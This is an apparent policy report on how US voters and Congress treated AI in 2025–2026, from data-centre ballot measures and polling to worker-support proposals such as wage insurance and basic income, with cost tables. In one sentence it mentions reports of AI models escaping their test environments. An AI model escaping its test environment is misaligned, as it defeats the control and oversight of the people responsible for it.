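On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

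These votes on data centres are stronger evidence than a poll because they had consequences. But a ballot measure, like a poll, puts the issue in front of people, so the results show their opinion of data centres more than how much attention they give them. The places that held votes were also unlikely to be typical, since someone there cared enough to put the question on the ballot.

The effect on votes for Congress is much less clear. CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly Republican. CBS News (2026) also found that opponents of data centres in Ohio's Senate race supported the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown. But when a large majority of voters share a view, the winning candidate will usually lead among them whether or not that view changed anyone's vote.

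Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Britschgi says this is because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try the issue. Neither the exit polls nor the advertising data can distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing similar voters who did and did not hear the message.

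Voters may want AI companies punished even if they give AI little attention. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question did not measure support for preparing for AI.

### Which party voters trust on AI

In Pew's July survey, 22 per cent of adults agreed with the Democratic Party on AI policy, 23 per cent with the Republicans and 51 per cent with neither. That last figure was by far the highest among the twelve policy areas covered, with the budget deficit next at 33 per cent. Only 17 per cent strongly agreed with either party on AI. Pew asked half its sample this question, 1,793 people, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

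In November, Hart Research polled voters in battleground areas for Climate Power, a campaign group with a stake in the result, and found a 21-point advantage for Democrats on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The 22-point difference from Pew's July poll does not measure a swing, because Pew asked all adults about AI policy in general. Democrats may have gained trust on data centres without gaining any on what to do for displaced workers.

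### Attention in Congress

Legislators' beliefs about voters can matter as much as voters' own views. In April 2026 Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Six per cent named AI or data centres (7 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans), while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living, according to the outlet's *The Canvass Capitol Hill*.

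This means that 94 per cent of staff left AI out of the top three, not that staff thought only 6 per cent of voters cared about it. Leaving AI out was a good forecast of the polls that asked voters to choose among issues. The figure also does not show what the staff themselves considered important. They may have worried about AI and still judged that their employers would gain few votes from it.

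Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that candidates' comments about data centres went from mostly positive to significantly negative. Both parties shifted in this direction, and Republicans were more negative than Democrats. However, posts are weak evidence of what candidates will do in office, because a candidate can publish dozens without promising any action.

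Hearings, bills and laws are better measures because they take progressively more of a legislature's time. A hearing takes a committee's morning and commits nobody to a vote. A count of AI hearings can also hide differences in their subjects. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race", which concerned computing power and competition with China. The hearing would be included in the count, but it is little evidence that senators were interested in helping displaced workers.

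A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, and in recent Congresses only about 2 per cent of bills have become law. Members introduce many bills to signal a position or prepare for a later Congress. A rising number of AI bills therefore shows that more members want to be seen working on AI. This is some evidence of attention, but poor evidence that the bills will pass.

Counting laws is a stricter test, but it requires care about what to include. Important AI provisions are often part of much larger bills. Some relevant bills might not mention AI in their titles, and extended unemployment benefits would help people who lost their jobs for any reason, including AI. The main examples from the 2025–2026 Congress show how much a bill's stage and type of policy matter.

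| Measure | Stage reached | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, against intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Law, May 2025 | Rule |
| Ten-year restriction on state AI rules, part of a budget bill | Passed the House only, 2025 | Limit on rules |
| Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, part of the annual defence act | Law, December 2025 | Security preparation, on a small scale |
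| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Bill, autumn 2026 | Worker preparation |
| Wyden's unemployment benefits | Bill, autumn 2026 | Worker preparation |
| Token tax to fund jobs | Bill, autumn 2026 | Worker preparation |

These six are examples, not a full count. The two that became law were narrow and cheap. The three that would spend large sums on workers were introduced in the last months of a two-year Congress, and bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress must start again in the next one.

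Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. A week after the election, at a Newsweek event that Mills covered, he was asked how policymakers could respond. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet".

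## Explaining why attention lagged and what raised it

By mid-2025 executives and some officials were warning about AI, yet Congress spent almost no time that year on preparing for it. Attention rose in 2026, mainly because of data centres. General theories of politics explain part of this pattern. The rest is related to how voters treat preparedness of any kind and to features of AI itself.

### Theories of political attention

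The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, with the environment as his main example. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Gradually they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. The old issue still gets more attention than it did at the start, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the peak usually survive.

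The first stage describes 2025 well, but the second fits only the data-centre part of 2026, when voters in many towns could back a ban as a quick solution. Nobody showed similar confidence about solving job losses. Downs also thought that attention fades fastest when a problem hurts only a minority. Electricity bills reach nearly every household, so interest in them may last longer than interest in the hiring prospects of young graduates.

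John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington, argued in 1984 that recognition of problems, work on proposals and the political mood develop largely separately. When all three are favourable at once, a policy window opens briefly for people with a proposal ready. In 2025 the problem was mostly a forecast, the proposals were mostly slogans, and the White House favoured light regulation. The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the political mood. By then senators had drafted some bills on workers, but Andrew Mamo's remark a week after the vote suggests that few candidates had an answer they were ready to defend, while opponents of data centres had one simple enough to put on a ballot paper.

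Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy changes little for years and then changes sharply. Congress can leave hundreds of issues to committees and agencies, but its leaders can deal with only a few at a time, so specialists who broadly agree with each other run most policies and make small changes. Outsiders can disrupt this arrangement by describing the issue in a new way or taking it to a different institution. Attention then spreads quickly, and policy may change a great deal at once. In federal budgets, Baumgartner and Jones found many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce.

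Local politics followed this pattern closely in 2026. Developers had presented data centres as a source of jobs and tax revenue, but opponents talked about power bills and moved the decision from local boards to voters. There was no comparable jump in Congress, where preparation for AI remained in the long period of little change.

All three theories explain events better than they predict them. After any burst of legislation, an observer can say that a window had opened, but a senator in 2025 could not have used any of these theories to work out when to have a bill ready.

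### Why voters reward relief more than preparedness

Some of the neglect may have nothing to do with AI. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined how Americans voted after their government spent money on disasters. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent almost 16 times as much on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, as on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Relief averaged $3.05 billion a year and preparedness $195 million.

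The study covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. It compared each county's vote for the president's party with disaster damage and federal spending there over the previous three years. Some counties always lean towards one party, and some years are bad for the president everywhere, so the study adjusted for both. It then tested whether a county that got more money than usual also voted for the president's party more than usual.

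Relief spending won votes, but only when the government paid it directly to recipients, not when it went on public work such as clearing debris. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in relief nationally, about $122 million, would win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

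Healy and Malhotra also tested some obvious explanations for the difference. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have counted for more, but it had about the same effect as spending over three years. If voters were crediting the wrong president, preparedness projects that began and ended within one term should have won votes, but they did not.

They then estimated how much preparedness saves. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle. One per cent of the spending was $6.7 million and 0.105 per cent of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within one cycle. Flood defences keep working after that cycle, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest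 a year, the savings in successive cycles are worth about $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15.

The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13. It is an average over past projects, and an extra dollar would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. The estimate also does not transfer to AI, because engineers know much more about how a levee affects a flood than anyone knows about how a training course will affect an accountant in 2030.

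Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that election results are a poor measure of what voters want. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent preferred spending on disaster prevention and 20 per cent preferred spending on relief. They also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased people's willingness to re-elect the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention. Voters had also approved 82 per cent of the prevention measures that state legislatures had put to them since 1990, compared with 75 per cent of legislature-referred measures in general, though there were only eleven prevention measures.

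Both studies may be right. The survey told people what the governor had spent, whereas voters seldom hear about a flood that a levee prevented. Legislators may make this worse because, according to research that Gilens and colleagues cite, state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief, and so have little reason to advertise prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on another study that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits rather than to inexperience with disasters. But the survey by Gilens and colleagues did not use a random sample, and respondents could praise prevention without giving anything up.

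A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The earlier survey allowed two answers, which explains part of the drop but probably doesn't explain all of such a large one.

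For AI, relief means paying people who have lost their jobs, and preparedness means training them beforehand. If voters behave as Healy and Malhotra found, a senator will win more votes by sending cheques after layoffs than by preventing them. Senator Wyden's unemployment bill would partly avoid this problem, because Congress would pass it in advance but workers would still receive a payment they could trace to it. Governments can also make preparation visible. In the late 1990s, a federal scheme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to Democrats in counties with grants than elsewhere. However, officials had selected the communities, so the grants may not explain the difference.

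### Obstacles particular to AI

Unlike floods, mass unemployment caused by AI has not happened before. In early 2026, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, 63 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce employment. Companies were slowing entry-level hiring and giving AI as the reason. This harms people who would otherwise have been hired, but they do not appear in layoff counts. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" that amplified worries about the economy without dominating the campaign.

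Experts also disagree about what is coming, so a legislator who would rather wait can cite the White House's more hopeful forecast. This disagreement probably matters more in Congress than among voters, who seemed to react little even to a definite date in the experiments below.

Many of the warnings come from companies that profit from AI. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that AI may replace junior staff, he is also saying that his company's product is very capable. The industry also funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants binding safety rules, while OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz funded a rival network that wants a single federal law to override state rules. Voters may well discount warnings from these sources. Researchers could test this by showing some people a warning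 attributed to an AI company and others the same warning attributed to an independent economist.

For most of the period neither party had a clear advantage on AI, though Democrats had one on data centres by November in the campaign group's poll covered by NJTODAY.NEWS. In July 2026, half of adults agreed with neither party on AI, and Gage divides AI politics into six factions that cut across party lines. A leader who raises an issue that divides the party risks a fight among colleagues.

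Competition from other issues is the best-supported explanation for the lag in attention. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports NBC exit-poll figures in which 90 per cent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living and 74 per cent the war in Iran, compared with 56 per cent for AI and data centres. A crowded agenda did not stop Congress from passing a narrow law against AI-generated intimate images in 2025, but it is more of an obstacle to a large programme, which needs months of work from several committees and a decision about money.

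### Experiments that warn people about automation

If attention lagged because people did not know what AI might do, telling them should increase support for preparation. Researchers have tested this in survey experiments by having a randomly chosen group read about automation and comparing its answers with those of the other respondents.

Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments before chatbots were in common use. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2019), greater awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. People also kept their views on trade and immigration, even after seeing evidence that automation was the larger threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

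In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults, varying the predicted arrival of transformative AI from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

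Information can change people's views even when its average effect is zero, because opposite effects can cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs. The findings made people less worried on average, because many had feared something worse. But the effect on which policies people wanted depended on their earlier beliefs, and different groups moved in opposite directions. An information campaign based on careful forecasts could therefore reassure as many people as it alarms.

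Other researchers have found that information does change some attitudes. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarises an experiment by Golin and Rauh in which learning about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on people's own plans to retrain. It also cites an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers had underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans when they found out. However, someone might plan to take a course without wanting to pay taxes for a public programme that trains other people.

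Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that most workers in Spain saw new technology at work as positive. Those who were worried tended to want the government to slow it down. They showed little extra demand for compensation, whether the researchers looked at existing worries or at the effect of an experiment. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to build support for a worker programme, because it suggests that alarm leads people to favour restricting technology.

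Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, also raises the question of whether people would want to live without work. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that most people would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income that fully replaced their pay, but a fifth of workers would stay even if it were 120 per cent of their pay. Respondents who work mainly for the money had the most negative view of AI's political effects and the strongest support for redistribution. They were also the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions, which might make them difficult allies for a programme that those institutions would have to run.

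Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a simple lack of information was the main cause of the delay. They are weaker evidence of how people would react to real layoffs, because reading a few paragraphs in a survey is a weak substitute for seeing a neighbour lose a job. Menon and Zhang also divided their 2,440 participants among several groups, so they could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

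### What raised attention in 2026

Data centres gave AI a cost that people could see. GZERO Media reports that electricity prices rose by 6.9 per cent in 2025, and that data centres accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the growth in electricity demand. Their share of the price rise may differ, since fuel costs and grid repairs also affect prices. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76 per cent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

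People also had complaints other than bills. In a national survey funded by OpenAI and run by the polling firm TrueDot, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres and 15 per cent chose harm from AI. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life.

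The fight over data centers was local largely because local governments could reject projects. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, said they were really the only ones who could (OPB, *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, 2026). They also judged a data center much as they would a Walmart.

Opposition to data centres grew over about a year. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, pointed to data centres as a factor in the November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. By January 2026, angry residents were crowding into town meetings that had once been quiet, and communities were learning from each other's fights (Fortune, 2026). In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centres by about two to one. Supporters hoped other towns would copy the measure (Katzenberger,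 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). At least eleven states were considering a pause on construction that spring (Canary Media, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). Voters in Monterey Park, California, then approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In August, voters in a Michigan congressional district chose Donavan McKinney, who had called for a federal moratorium (Inside Climate News, *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*).

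On 3 November, the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the 27 restrictions and statements of opposition that voters approved that day.

| What voters approved | Measures |
|---|---|
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centres | 12 |
| Full ban | 5 |
| Six-month pause | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
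| Statement of opposition with no legal force | 2 |
| Requirement for a public vote on large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantee from developers who seek tax breaks | 1 |

Lundry counted 47 measures, of which the restricting side won 46 with about 73 per cent of all votes. He found more support for restriction when a measure raised the subject of data centres more directly. Support averaged 81 per cent in advisory votes on having data centres in the area, and 51 per cent for procedural rules that did not mention them. New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town.

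In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71 per cent of respondents to an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Sherrod Brown won the state's Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

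Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue that voters could see and vote against. This reading is better supported than Reason's, which called it a data-centre election, partly because of an experiment in TrueDot's survey. When one group was asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". Another group, chosen at random, could first say that these positions had not influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent reported any influence.

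Layoffs and incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, probably added to the unease, though their effect is harder to detect. The share of workers afraid that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in the year to September. Reports of models escaping their test environments reached a wide audience only in the autumn, after most towns had settled what would be on their ballots. These reports may have alarmed legislators more than voters.

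### Whether this attention favours preparation

So far this attention has mostly favoured restriction. None of the 27 measures in Bonatesta's list paid for training, unemployment benefits or security work, partly because the votes were local. A town can refuse a building without a new budget, but it cannot extend unemployment insurance. The ballot results therefore do not show that the same voters would reject a worker programme.

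A ban in one town also does little to slow AI if the developer can build in the next county. It may protect residents from noise or a new power line while leaving their jobs just as exposed. Legislators could still decide that voting against data centres has dealt with AI, and move on to other issues. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that the result gives Democrats an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda, but this would again be a matter of rules.

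Large layoffs could change this, because they would give millions of people a direct interest in relief. Until then, the backlash is most likely to help preparation by raising money for it. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York campaigned in 2026 on raising their taxes. A higher electricity charge on data centres could lower other customers' bills, but it would do nothing for displaced workers. A tax could fund training for those workers if legislators wrote that into the law.

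## Choosing the economic measures

By November 2026 there were many proposals for helping workers. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), AI's effects on work were barely on the federal agenda until that year, when public anxiety and the coming election produced "a soup, not a plan".

Companies and think tanks wrote most of the proposals. In April, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), 13 pages of ideas that it called "intentionally early and exploratory". In May, *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, set out a programme of training and insurance. In June, Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposed different measures for different levels of unemployment. None of these documents has legal force, and Congress would have to turn any of them into a bill.

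Brookings sorts the measures into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes slow the replacement of workers by machines. In 2025, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Steers push employers and workers towards safer choices. New York bills, for example, would tax companies that replace people or deny those companies subsidies. Buffers soften the harm through training and income support. Shifts change how people earn a living, for instance by giving everyone a share of the wealth AI produces.

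Brakes are rules that cost the government little, but they don't help people who lose their jobs anyway. Most preparation programmes are buffers or shifts. Depending on the programme, people would get training, part of their lost wages, cash, a public job, shorter hours or a share in ownership.

### Training and help finding work

Almost every plan includes training, probably because both parties like it. Brookings describes skills as the centrepiece of the Trump administration's policy on AI and jobs, and finds that both Democratic and Republican states are expanding apprenticeships. Horwitz and Moller want the federal government to pay for technology teachers and classroom computers, and to create a "Flagship Apprenticeship University" in every state. They would also give American Job Centers, the local offices that help people find work, live data on vacancies, and reward the centers for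 placing people quickly.

Other proposals would pay employers to do the training. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists nine ideas that the company did not necessarily endorse, including a grant designed by the conservative think tank American Compass. Employers would receive $10,000 a year for each formal trainee, paid from existing subsidies for higher education. A hundred thousand trainees would cost $1 billion a year.

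The same list includes a proposal from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. She argues that the tax code favours machines over people, because a company can deduct the whole cost of an AI system at once but faces restrictions on deducting training. She would also abolish the $5,250 limit on tax-free educational assistance. Because of the limit, an employee whose company pays for a $12,000 course may owe tax on $6,750 of it.

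By June 2026 Anthropic was recommending measures of its own, including training grants tied to particular employers and industries, and tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. It also recommends federal funding for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter, since about 24 per cent of American workers hold a licence or certificate. A nurse or electrician who moves to another state could then start work sooner.

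Training does not create jobs. Brookings quotes former labour secretary Tom Perez, who called the American approach "train-and-pray". Evidence on whether retraining raises earnings is mixed, and the better results come from short courses connected to specific employers.

### Insurance against lost wages

The plans agree most on unemployment insurance. Horwitz and Moller propose a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility, and longer payments when layoffs rise. Anthropic wants extensions to start automatically and uniformly across states, because the existing extension scheme, created in 1970, often starts late. OpenAI's paper also proposes fast-response safety nets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Senator Wyden's bill would write a version of this into law. State offices would still pay the benefits, so a federal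 law could extend them without creating an agency.

However, unemployment insurance misses many of the people AI may affect first. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that millions of affected workers would get nothing under current rules. The early evidence of harm is in entry-level hiring, and graduates who have never had a job have no lost wages to insure. Anthropic proposes "basic needs relief", a monthly payment for people whose benefits have run out and for new entrants who can document a long job search. People who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care and child care, would get more.

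Wage insurance covers workers who find a new job at lower pay. Horwitz and Moller would offer it for a limited time to workers above a certain age, and give the example of a 56-year-old who loses a job to automation. The federal government has run a small version under Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. People aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2022, and the Labor Department has approved no new groups of workers since.

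Anthropic cites American research finding that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists wage-loss insurance among the kinds of support the foundation may fund, and that funding could produce newer evidence.

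The economist Robert Litan has argued for this kind of insurance for a quarter of a century. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying workers half of their lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, after they found a new job. Payments would end two years after the layoff, so workers who took a new job sooner would receive them for longer. Litan's later *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the details and cost of a strategy for workers displaced by AI. As a rough guide, if a million people each drew the full $10,000 that the old federal scheme allowed over two years, the payments would total $10 billion.

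Another idea on Anthropic's 2025 list would adapt the trade programme to automation. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest starting at about $700 million a year and letting the budget grow with job losses. At $10,000 a worker, the starting budget would help 70,000 people. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. If AI caused 1 per cent of those job losses, about 180,000 a year, the starting budget would reach fewer than half of the people affected.

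An automation programme also needs someone to decide whether AI caused a layoff, and even the employer may not know. That is a good reason to prefer insurance that pays regardless of the cause, as The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* does.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labour unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs come into contact with a union. This could rebuild union membership, which has fallen to just under 6 per cent of private-sector workers, but it would also give Republicans and many employers a new reason to oppose better benefits.

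### Cash, public jobs and shorter hours

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a basic income in case AI lowers the demand for workers more permanently. He would fund it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's framework doesn't specify an amount. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2025. The Treasury could send the money as it sent pandemic relief payments, so running a basic income would be much easier than funding it.

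Some on the left would rather protect work than replace it. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues for "universal economic dignity" in place of a basic income. The most ambitious version of that idea is a federal job guarantee. In 2021 Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts introduced a resolution calling for a legal right to a job, with pay of at least $15 an hour, health insurance and paid leave. The Labor Department would provide the money and local governments would plan the work. But a House resolution of this kind only states an opinion, so adopting it would not have given anyone a right to a job.

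The economists Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton estimated in 2018 that a similar guarantee would cost $543 billion a year. They assumed 9.7 million full-time jobs at about $56,000 each, including benefits and materials. The cost would rise quickly in a crisis, because the government would have to hire everyone who asked.

The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) suggests a smaller measure that would let workers choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits. Congress could start by expanding AmeriCorps, the national service programme, and hiring more people for the census. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* combines government jobs with mandatory severance pay and a tax on excess profits. The token-tax bill of autumn 2026 would also pay for public work if AI caused mass unemployment. Anthropic proposes more jobs in care and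 teaching, partly because it thinks work gives people something that income does not, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

OpenAI's paper also proposes trials of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026), and The Decoder reports that workers would lose no pay. Working 32 hours instead of 40 for the same pay raises a worker's hourly pay by 25 per cent. If AI makes each hour 25 per cent more productive, the employer can afford this but does not need to hire anyone else. If productivity does not change, the employer needs 125 people to do the work of 100, and its wage bill rises by a quarter. A shorter week can therefore share the gains from AI with existing workers or create jobs at a high cost to employers, but it cannot fully do both.

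### A share in ownership

If AI moves income from workers to investors, governments could give everyone a share of investment returns. OpenAI proposes a state-managed public wealth fund. AI companies would help provide the starting capital, the fund would buy long-term assets, and Americans would later receive dividends even if they owned no shares themselves, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. The British researchers Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy have proposed an "AI Bond" that would invest in the industry and spread the returns across the United Kingdom.

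Anthropic would begin with individual investment accounts. A 2025 law already puts $1,000 into one for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent, extend them to young adults and workers exposed to AI, and eventually cover all working-age adults. People could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. AI companies could contribute shares.

These accounts help slowly, as Anthropic admits. If $1,000 grows at 5 per cent a year after inflation, it becomes about $2,400 in eighteen years but only $1,280 in five. The $2,400 might help a child born in 2026, but the $1,280 would replace less than two weeks' pay for an adult who loses a job paying $52,000 a year in 2031. To help such adults, Congress would have to deposit far more than $1,000 for each of them.

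| Measure | Who would benefit | Who would run it | Cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer training grants | Trainees | Federal government and employers | $10,000 a trainee each year | Think-tank proposal |
| Automation adjustment assistance | Workers displaced by automation | Probably the Labor Department | About $700 million a year at first | Proposal; the trade programme it copies lapsed in 2022 |
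| Longer unemployment benefits | Laid-off workers who qualify | State unemployment offices | Rises with unemployment | Wyden's bill |
| Wage insurance | Mostly older workers who take a pay cut | Federal government | Up to $10,000 a worker on the old terms | Proposal; the federal version lapsed in 2022 |
| Basic income | Everyone | Probably the Treasury | $3.2 trillion a year at $1,000 a month per adult | Idea |
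| Job guarantee | Adults who want a job | Labor Department and local governments | $543 billion a year (2018 estimate) | Non-binding resolution, introduced 2021 |
| 32-hour week at full pay | People in work | Employers | 25 per cent more per hour worked | Proposed trials |
| Capital accounts | Children, later adults | Treasury | $1,000 a child at present | Law for births in 2025–2028; expansion proposed |
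| Public wealth fund | All citizens | A new public fund | Depends on the starting capital | Idea |

### What one displaced worker would receive

Most US workers who are highly exposed to AI are fairly well placed to cope with losing their jobs. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed workers were in occupations whose workers could generally manage a change of job. Another 6.1 million were both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, many of them in clerical work.

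Suppose a 56-year-old billing clerk earns $52,000 a year, or $1,000 a week. Her employer replaces her department with software. She is out of work for 40 weeks and then finds a job at $700 a week. Over the two years after the layoff she earns $44,800 instead of $104,000, a loss of $59,200. In a worse case she finds no job in those two years and loses the full $104,000.

Suppose her state pays unemployment benefits of $500 a week, half her old wage. The table shows what she would receive before tax over the two years if she qualified for each scheme. It uses the old federal terms for wage insurance and assumes that Wyden's bill would not change her weekly benefit.

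| Scheme | New job after 40 weeks | No job in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits for 26 weeks | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Benefits for up to 52 weeks, as in Wyden's bill at 8.5 per cent unemployment | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Wage insurance | $9,600 | $0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Guaranteed public job at $15 an hour until she finds another | $24,000 | $62,400 |

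Wage insurance would pay her half of the $300 weekly gap, or $150, for the 64 weeks she spends in the new job. She could receive this as well as unemployment benefits. With 52 weeks of benefits available, the two schemes together would pay $29,600, exactly half of what she lost. Wage insurance would also give her more reason to accept the job, by raising her gain over benefits from $200 a week to $350.

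If she finds no job, wage insurance pays nothing and unemployment benefits end after a year at most. The basic income continues, though her neighbour who kept a job gets the same $24,000. The public job pays the most in that case because it is full-time work, but it leaves her less time to look for a better one.

Her age and where she lives matter as much as the choice of scheme. At 49 she would have been too young for the old wage insurance. Florida has paid no more than $275 a week in unemployment benefits, for as little as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so she might receive $3,300 there instead of $13,000. A national minimum would reduce such differences.

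She may also lose her health insurance, which Edwards considers the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. The average premium for one person in an employer's plan was $9,325 in 2025, according to the health research organisation KFF. Federal law generally lets a laid-off worker stay on the employer's plan if she pays the whole premium and a 2 per cent fee. Forty weeks of coverage would cost her about $7,300, more than half of her $13,000 in benefits.

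### Small job losses and large ones

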